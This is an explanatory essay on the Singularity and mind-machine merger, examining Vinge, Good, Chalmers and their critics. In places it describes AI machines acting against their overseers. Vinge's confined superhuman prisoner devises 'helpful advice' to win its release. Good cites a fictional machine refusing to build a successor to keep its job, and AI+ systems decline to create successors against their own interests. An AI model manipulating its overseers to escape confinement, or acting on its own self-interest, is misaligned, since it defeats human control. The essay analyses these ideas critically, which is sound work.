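# The Singularity and the merging of minds with machines: the accounts and their critics

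## What the Singularity and mind-machine merger mean

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a supposed point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds people's ability to predict or control it. Mind-machine merger is the joining of a human mind with computing systems so closely that they work as one mind. Many people treat the two as a single event. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise both ideas, includes the merger in his definition of the Singularity. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he described a hybrid intelligence whose non-biological part comes to predominate, and said "that's basically what we mean by the singularity". The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, calls merger a "twist" that Kurzweil added to an existing idea.

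The Singularity and a merger of minds with machines could each happen without the other. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) lists four possible outcomes for people in a world with machines more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation from the machines, life beside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent too. Only integration, which Chalmers prefers, is a merger. In the other three, machines surpass people who have stayed as they were. A merger can also happen without a superior machine. A paralysed patient who moves a cursor through electrodes in the brain has joined nerve tissue to a computer, but that connection does not make the next computer arrive sooner.

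Merging with machines could also cause the Singularity. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) covers accounts in which the superior minds are amplified humans with unbounded memory and ever faster recall. In these accounts, people with improved brains would design the next improvement, and no separate machine would have to overtake them.

### Three senses of "Singularity"

The word "Singularity" has several meanings, even apart from merger. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. One is the moment when technological growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind. Sandberg found three main groups of meanings, which match the schools that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007).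 Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim. The strong claims make riskier predictions, so they better show what a believer should expect to see.

Yudkowsky calls Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely. If that is true, a measure such as computations per second per dollar should stay near a straight line on a logarithmic chart for decades, and the predicted technologies should arrive near their forecast dates. A long flat stretch or a sudden leap far above the line would count against the view.

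Another school, "event horizon", takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. It holds that to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least that intelligent yourself. In its strong version, the future after such minds appear is therefore absolutely unpredictable. The view is usually associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay spread the term "Singularity". Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that anyone who could tell where it would move could play as well as it did. The view implies that even the best-informed people's forecasts will fail once greater-than-human minds are at work. No growth figure could confirm or refute this, and failed forecasts would be only weak evidence for it, because forecasts also fail for ordinary reasons. The chess example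 also suggests that "absolutely" is too strong, since a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still be fairly confident that it will win.

An intelligence explosion is a process in which gains in machine intelligence cause further gains. The idea rests on the statistician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In the strong version, each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point, until the process meets physical limits. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "singularity". If the claim is right, we should see AI systems doing the work that improves AI, with each round of gains leading to the next. A business boom or a rush of new products would not be enough evidence, since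 either could happen without this feedback. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* identifies three loops where the feedback could occur: software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much evidence it would take to tell an explosion from steady growth. They used a simplified process in which improvements arrive one at a time and each may or may not make the next arrive sooner. By their formula, an observer who accepts a 5% chance of error needs to watch about 28 improvements if each one raises the rate by 4%, and about 69 if each raises it by only 1%. The formula assumes that the observer knows the starting rate and the size of the supposed effect and sees every improvement as it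 happens, whereas real observers see published papers and model releases.

The core claims of the three schools support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That forecast contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that no such forecast is possible, and the intelligence explosion school, which holds that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law predicts. Kahn reports that technology executives declared in 2026 that the Singularity had begun. The contradictions matter for that claim because evidence for the Singularity in one sense can be evidence against it in another.

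### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a sensible value, in the simplest case because it goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. If a quantity $A$ grows in proportion to its size, so that $dA/dt = kA$, it doubles at regular intervals but is finite at every date. With a doubling time of ten years, it reaches four times its starting size after 20 years and about a million times after 200.

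Suppose instead that the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, each taking half as long as the one before. The times add up:

$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + \dots = 20 \text{ years.}$$

After $n$ doublings the elapsed time is $20(1 - 1/2^n)$ years, which comes as close to 20 as anyone likes and never passes it. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the twentieth year ends. The smooth curve through these points is a hyperbola,

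$$A(t) = A_0 \cdot \frac{20}{20 - t},$$

and its denominator reaches zero at $t = 20$. Most of the growth crowds into the last moments. The tenth doubling, which brings the quantity to about a thousand times its starting size, comes a week before the end. The twentieth, at about a million times, comes ten minutes before it. The law behind this curve is $dA/dt = kA^2$, and any power of $A$ greater than 1 also produces a finite date.

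In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) traces the best-known use of this sum to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If the researchers behind this progress were programs running on the new chips, each doubling would make them twice as fast, and the next would take half as long. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, with the total approaching four years.

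Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. If the $n$th doubling takes $10/n$ years (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the doubling times fall towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, so the quantity never becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the corresponding law as $dA/dt = A \log A$ and notes that even Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than one with a vertical asymptote, because he thought a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

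Another obstacle is that each round of improvement takes time. In the 20-year example, the thirteenth doubling would have to finish in less than a day. If training a model or making a chip always takes at least some fixed time, however short, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date, and the quantity stays finite. Li and colleagues proved that in their own models, any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it prevents the blow-up. Growth can still be very fast, since even one doubling a day, which is only exponential, multiplies a quantity a thousandfold in ten days.

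People have drawn false predictions from hyperbolas before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and, as Li and colleagues recount, got a singularity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population had departed from the curve by the 1970s, and the date has now passed without it becoming infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions expects a literal infinity. Something the model leaves out must take over before the date when the curve reaches infinity, but the curve may still describe a long period of growth until then. None of Yudkowsky's three senses of the Singularity requires a mathematical singularity. Accelerating change requires only exponential growth, and the event horizon doesn't involve a growth law.

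### Four kinds of merger

People use "merging with machines" to mean anything from carrying a phone to leaving the body behind. The mildest kind is everyday reliance on devices. The Irish crystallographer Bernal (1929), in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, thought it began when an ape-like ancestor first picked up a stone, and he counted clothes and spectacles as parts of "an effective human body". Phones and AI assistants add to the list. But the owner can put them down, and they stay outside the skin, so they count as merger only on a generous reading of "one mind".

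A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. The brain stays intact, and the signals bypass the eyes, ears and fingers. An interface that only reads lets someone control a machine by intention alone, but does not improve their ability to think. The larger hopes also depend on writing signals to the brain. Publishers Weekly's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes a forecast of interfaces that would expand the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud.

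Nanotechnology would make the connection from inside the brain, using what Kurzweil calls nanobots, robots small enough to work among individual neurons. He explains the appeal in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*: the neocortex could not keep expanding in human evolution because a larger skull would have made birth impossible, but computers outside the head have no such limit.

The same tiny devices could replace neurons as well as connect them. Chalmers describes a procedure called nanotransfer, in which a device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour, takes its place and moves on to the next, until none of the original cells remains. The result is uploading, the supposed transfer of a person to a computer by emulating that person's brain. "Merger" describes any complete upload poorly, because only the machine remains. A cruder method is to freeze the brain, cut it into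 thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the result into a computer model, which destroys the original brain. When Chalmers wrote, no scanning technology in prospect could copy a living brain in enough detail without harming it.

### Bernal, von Neumann and Licklider

Bernal had described nearly this whole range in 1929, before there were electronic computers. He began with the body's waste of energy, calling the limbs of a "civilized worker" parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in the food. He supposed that sooner or later an eminent physiologist with a broken neck would have to choose between his body and his life, and would keep his brain alive with its nerves wired to apparatus. In time this might become the normal second half of life. After sixty to 120 years in the flesh, a person would undergo surgery and re-education and emerge as a brain in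 a short cylinder, bathed in fluid, with periscopes, microphones and detachable limbs. Brains joined by wire or radio would form compound minds that outlived their members. Finally, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells, which Bernal said, without giving an argument, "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

Bernal called the account a fable, yet thought that it "or something like it" had about an even chance of coming true. He also thought a minority of scientists and technicians might remake themselves and leave for space, with the rest of humanity left in a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants never noticed. The scheme has no runaway process. The superior minds are all human in origin, artificial life serves them, and Bernal thought the change might be as gradual as the first appearance of life on Earth.

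The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later writers often attribute the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam does not make clear which of them used it. He puts no quotation marks around it, though he does around von Neumann's words in the previous sentence. He also gives no date for the conversation, and in a December 1957 letter to Robert Oppenheimer he described his draft as "written in haste". Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and a limit on foresight, but does not mention intelligent machines or an intelligence explosion.

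Two years later the psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership modelled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He had recorded his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. He hoped to see brains and computers "coupled together very tightly", but the equipment he asked for was shared computers and better memory, displays and languages. This would take everyday reliance on a device as far as it could go without connecting anything to the nerves.

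Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary, conceding that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added, but he expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

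## Vinge's Singularity as the point where prediction fails

Licklider placed the age of dominant machines in the distant future. A generation later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote the essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He had published his first piece on the idea ten years earlier in the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

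The essay repeats Ulam's recollection of the conversation with von Neumann, but Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge lists four ways the event could happen. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. In the last three, people are part of the superior mind, and in two of those they join with computers.

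Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one would be enough, but the routes are not independent. The first three all need better computer hardware, as he noted, so a stall in hardware would hold them all back. At a 1992 workshop that the essay describes, most participants thought hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come. Vinge still said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. By the time of his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he was more worried that nobody would learn to write software that could make use of the hardware.

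### The analogy with evolution

Vinge compares the Singularity with the rise of human beings. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action and reject a bad idea without trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. Developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

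The economist Robin Hanson questioned this step in 1998, when he organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate in which thirteen people commented and Vinge replied. In *Singularity* (1998), a post to the debate's mailing list, Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years, though brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it. Both objections count against speed as the main cause. They count less against the idea that a new way of solving problems can matter as much as imagination did, but that idea gives no figure for how fast the change would be.

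Vinge took the possibility of a very fast Singularity seriously. In a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he called a transition of about a hundred hours frightening but imaginable, and said most of his friends thought it terribly unlikely. He pointed to the Slammer computer worm, which by his recollection had reached the vulnerable machines across the world in about 20 minutes. But the worm was a finished program copying itself, so its spread is evidence of how fast a network can distribute a new mind but little evidence of how long it would take to design one.

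Vinge expected prediction to fail because the Singularity would bring intelligence greater than our own. Speed alone would not make the future unintelligible, since people can study a fast process afterwards. In his comparison with animals, he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand an interview, and slowing the interview down would not help. People forecast technology by asking what inventors and buyers much like themselves would do with better tools. They can no longer work out what the inventors would think of once the inventors are more intelligent than they are. The 1993 essay therefore calls the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded".

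Vinge had met this problem as a writer of fiction. In a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, he recalls that the editor John Campbell turned down his story about an amplified human, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. *Re: The Singularity*, a 1998 post on the mailing list that later hosted Hanson's debate, distinguishes this worry from ordinary forecasting error. People in 1798 could not have predicted 1898 either, but Vinge's concern was that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities.

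### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind that thinks as a person does, only faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind, though he admits it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly thinks it would not unless somebody rewired it first.

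The limit on prediction depends on strong superhumanity, because a mind that was only fast would reach conclusions that people could have reached given enough time. But the comparison with a dog does not prove that there is a step above human beings like the one from dogs to humans. In the 1998 debate, Hanson contended that any creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

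Vinge thinks weak superhumanity would be enough to defeat confinement. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed restricting superhuman machines physically or by rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house, able to communicate only in limited ways with masters who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to release. The plan works only if the masters act on the advice, but if they never did, they would have little reason to keep the prisoner.

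Vinge doubted that built-in rules, such as the laws that govern Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, would keep machines safe. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so people competing with one another would favour the more dangerous kind. He expected bans to fail for the same reason, because each advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that someone else would make it. This part of his argument concerns people before the Singularity, whom we can study in the ordinary way. It would be wrong if safety rules reduced a machine's ability only slightly, or if governments could agree to forgo the advantage and check that others did too, but Vinge simply assumes that neither is true.

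### The case for intelligence amplification

Vinge thought the Singularity could be neither prevented nor confined, so he looked for ways to influence how it began. He recommended more attention to intelligence amplification, raising human intelligence through computer networks and interfaces. He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI. Humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, he reasoned, so building on them should be easier than first working out what a mind is and then making one. He already counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small gain. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

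Most of the projects he proposed were ordinary computer science:

- programs for hard optimisation problems that would let a person steer the search by intuition;
- art made jointly by people and graphics software;
- chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer;
- interfaces that did not tie the user to a desk;
- decision-support programs that would take guidance from the user as well as give it;
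- software to make a group of people more effective than its members;
- the Internet as a combined tool of people and machines, which he thought might bring on the Singularity before anything else.

These projects extend Licklider's partnership without connecting to the nervous system, but Vinge's others do connect to it. He suggested starting with artificial limbs, where engineers could already connect nerves to silicon. A link into the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and since people learn so flexibly, it might not matter exactly which neurons it reached. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but its designers would have to know the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes precisely. Adding a new pathway of that capacity to an adult brain would be much harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal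 embryos, whose brains would develop with the electrodes already in place.

These obstacles weaken the claim that amplification is the easier route. The simple links require little knowledge of the brain, but the high-capacity links that Vinge hoped would enlarge a mind require a great deal. His argument is stronger for networks and software, which leave the brain as it is, but it is less clear that these would produce a superhuman mind.

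Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was also clearly safer, but concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge himself warned that a mind made from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person, because human beings evolved to treat competition as deadly. He was more hopeful in *time will tell*, a later interview with Richard Marshall in 3:AM Magazine. He said that people could improve a lot morally, and that amplification would give them a means of guiding the transition and helping minds of a human kind to survive. How well they guided it would still depend on which people were involved.

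Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. He thought a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It would have to grow, and after enough growth it might feel little kinship with the person it had been. Amplified minds would also exchange information far faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. Knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost in this new era, but he thought it would be too different to fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds.

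### What can still be predicted

Vinge stated the limit on prediction more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, he said things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Under criticism in 1998, he claimed only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and Hanson found it hard to object to that. Yet in the 2007 talk he again said that events after a Singularity would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, so long-term planning was impractical if one was coming.

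The main objection to the limit also comes from Yudkowsky's example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator estimates the probability that Deep Blue would choose each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator has exactly the same expectations about the next move for both programs, but very different expectations about the game.

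Suppose the spectator gives a strange-looking queen sacrifice a 2% chance of being played. If Deep Blue plays it, the spectator should suspect that Deep Blue has found something good, and expect its opponent to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays it, it probably picked a bad move by chance, and the spectator should expect its opponent to do better. The difference comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win. A spectator who could calculate every line of play would not need that knowledge.

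Vinge's argument rules out any forecast that requires the forecaster to find the superior mind's solution first. This means nobody can predict the designs of its inventions, the theories it will discover or the order in which it will do things, so nobody can give a detailed timetable of technologies after the Singularity. The argument also rules out safety plans that depend on listing every trick a confined machine might try. The exception, as Arbital notes, is a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where even a superhuman mind could not surprise a competent player.

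We can still predict what a superhuman mind will achieve if we know its goal and have reason to think it capable of reaching it. We can also predict some of the means it will use. In another of Arbital's examples, people who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Physical and mathematical limits would still hold. Vinge told his critics that his Singularity did not make anything infinite, and that he did not expect superhuman minds to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

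Vinge himself makes some forecasts of this kind. He predicts that the prisoner will get out of the house, though he doesn't say how, and that strongly superhuman minds will vary the speed of their communication. He also compares the Singularity to an avalanche that people could start in better or worse ways. If nothing after the event were predictable, people would have no reason to prefer one way of starting it to another.

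However, prediction is easier in chess than it would be after a Singularity, because chess has fixed rules and everybody knows what counts as winning. If people do not know what a superhuman mind wants, they can learn almost nothing about what will happen to them from the forecast that it will succeed. An enhanced person's aims might also change as the mind grew. The objection refutes the claim that everything beyond the Singularity is unknowable, but the most important forecasts still depend on knowing the aims of the minds involved.

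Vinge told Orban that when he met the roboticist Hans Moravec at a conference in 1982, Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would seem smooth and intelligible to someone taking part. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge conceded that his limit on prediction might not matter to people who became more intelligent along the way. But they would understand each stage only as they reached it, so planning to be enhanced does not help a person predict the later stages today.

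## The argument that machines would design smarter machines

Vinge's limit on prediction applies once minds greater than ours exist, but it does not explain how a machine slightly more intelligent than people would lead to one vastly more intelligent. The usual explanation, from Good (1965) in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is that the machines would take over the work of design. Good set this out in one paragraph of a long paper on memory and meaning in the brain. The mathematician Alan Turing had already remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to a timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

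### Good's argument

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
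5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends on the premise that the machine would be better than people at designing machines. A machine that beat people at everything else might be very useful, but it would not start an intelligence explosion.

There is a gap between steps 3 and 4. By definition the machine can design better machines than people can, but it does not follow that it can design a machine better than itself. Chalmers fills the gap by supposing that people designed the first machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. If it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This shows that each generation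 is better than the last, but not by how much.

Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine could be built mainly because of a guess about cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if such a machine were possible, it seemed "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. An earlier version of his argument, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers would then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it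 to design a larger and more economical one.

He guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. The missed dates count against his estimates of cost and difficulty, but not against the numbered steps, which contain no dates.

Good also considered how the process might fail. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" below the level of gifted people, in which case the best hope of explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, but thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He gave no comparable reason for expecting the machine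 to be docile, and steps 1 to 4 do not imply that it would be.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. It concludes that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The premises and the conclusion all include the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

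Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to support the premise that there will be AI. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that a simulation that behaved like a person would count as AI. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might have no real understanding or consciousness. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

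Chalmers also argues that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, people, who can use foresight, should be able to produce it faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that evolution might produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck. Any beings who ask how likely intelligence was to evolve must live where it did, so their existence is little evidence about the odds. In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

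The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He points out that ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulation is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent brain. Emulation therefore best supports the first premise, that there will be AI, but does little to support the step to AI+. Chalmers expects machine learning or artificial evolution to provide an extendible method, perhaps with emulations speeding up the research. This seems reasonable for machine learning, where developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

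### Where the induction can break

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion, which Chalmers turns into a mathematical induction. Each system creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed ratio. If that ratio is $r$, and the human designers have intelligence $I_0$, then after $n$ generations

$$I_n \geq r^n I_0.$$

For any $r$ greater than 1, this eventually exceeds any given level. Chalmers suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence.

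Suppose the human designers score 100 on some suitable scale and each generation scores 10% higher than the last. Now suppose the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before: 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on.

| Generation | Gain always 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
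| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With constant gains, the machines pass a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation, while with halving gains they never exceed the human level by more than about 21%. Every machine in both columns designs a better one than itself, so Good's reasoning holds in both cases. Whether the result is an explosion or a modest improvement depends only on the size of the gains.

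Growth can also be too slow to matter even if it never levels off. If the $n$th gain is 10% divided by $n$ (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence rises without limit but takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach a hundred times the human level.

None of these figures shows how long the process would take. At a year per generation, 49 generations would take about half a century. Chalmers gets a faster process by adding that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

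To rule out shrinking gains, Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can create must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can create. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system through 49 generations.

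The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can reach a limit. Chalmers answered that the argument rules out such a series because it defines each successor as exceeding its creator by at least a fixed amount. This keeps the induction valid, but it leaves open whether real machines would keep producing successors that improve on them by that much.

Chalmers discusses three reasons machines might not design smarter machines. The first is that human intelligence might already be near the highest level possible. He finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop there, and I think most readers would agree. The second is that people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, even if such a thing is possible. The third, which he regards as perhaps the most serious, is that the gains in intelligence might diminish with each generation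 of machines.

Chalmers's case against diminishing gains is weaker. He points out that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But this compares the importance of their inventions, while the proportionality thesis concerns how intelligent the inventions are. The example also covers only one generation, and the induction needs dozens. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the argument mainly because he finds its growth assumptions implausible. Chalmers said in his reply to commentators that the argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

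His fallback argument is that even if machines came close to the limit of intelligence, they could still be faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and thinks its effect would be close to a Singularity.

A parody from a teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences shows how much Good's argument depends on the thesis. In the parody, a superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this, though it has the same form as Good's argument. Chalmers suggests that nobody may know how to train the first superteacher, and that the capacity of pupils' brains may make the gains shrink. Defenders of Good can reply that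 a machine's designers can change its "brain" as well as what it learns. That removes one cause of shrinking gains, but there may be others.

### Defeaters

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, the systems may never use their ability to design smarter ones. Chalmers calls the obstacles that would prevent this "defeaters" and divides them into unfavourable circumstances and lack of motivation. Unfavourable circumstances include disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of energy, money or other resources. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of resources, though he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+.

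Chalmers thinks motivation is the more likely obstacle. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Like the machine in Good's story, AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged successors to be against their interests. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create greater AI could overcome this reluctance if it came first, but if it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to stop it.

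The conclusion is therefore conditional on capable systems continuing to use their abilities, and it includes no probability that they will. Allowing for defeaters does not make the conclusion empty, because Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a Singularity as a defeater. Diminishing gains, for example, would make the argument itself fail rather than count as a defeater.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

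The table assumes that "10% more intelligent" means something. The psychologist Steven Pinker, among others, doubts that superintelligence is a clear idea. He debated the scaling of language models with the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. According to the blog New Savanna (2022), Pinker asked for the specific mechanisms behind superintelligence and complained that Aaronson was offering "superpowers" instead. Calling an ability a superpower describes its effect without explaining what produces it.

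Pinker continues the dispute in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", starting with the imagined machine that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity after seeming safe. These criticisms concern what a superintelligence would do to people. Good's steps 1 to 4 do not imply that a superintelligence would be hostile, so the demand for a mechanism challenges them more directly.

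The writer Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence, whatever it is, comes in quantities. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and a later survey that found about seventy expert definitions. IQ scores do not supply such quantities, because they rank people against one another. Someone with an IQ of 110 is not 10% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that match our intuitive judgements reasonably well.

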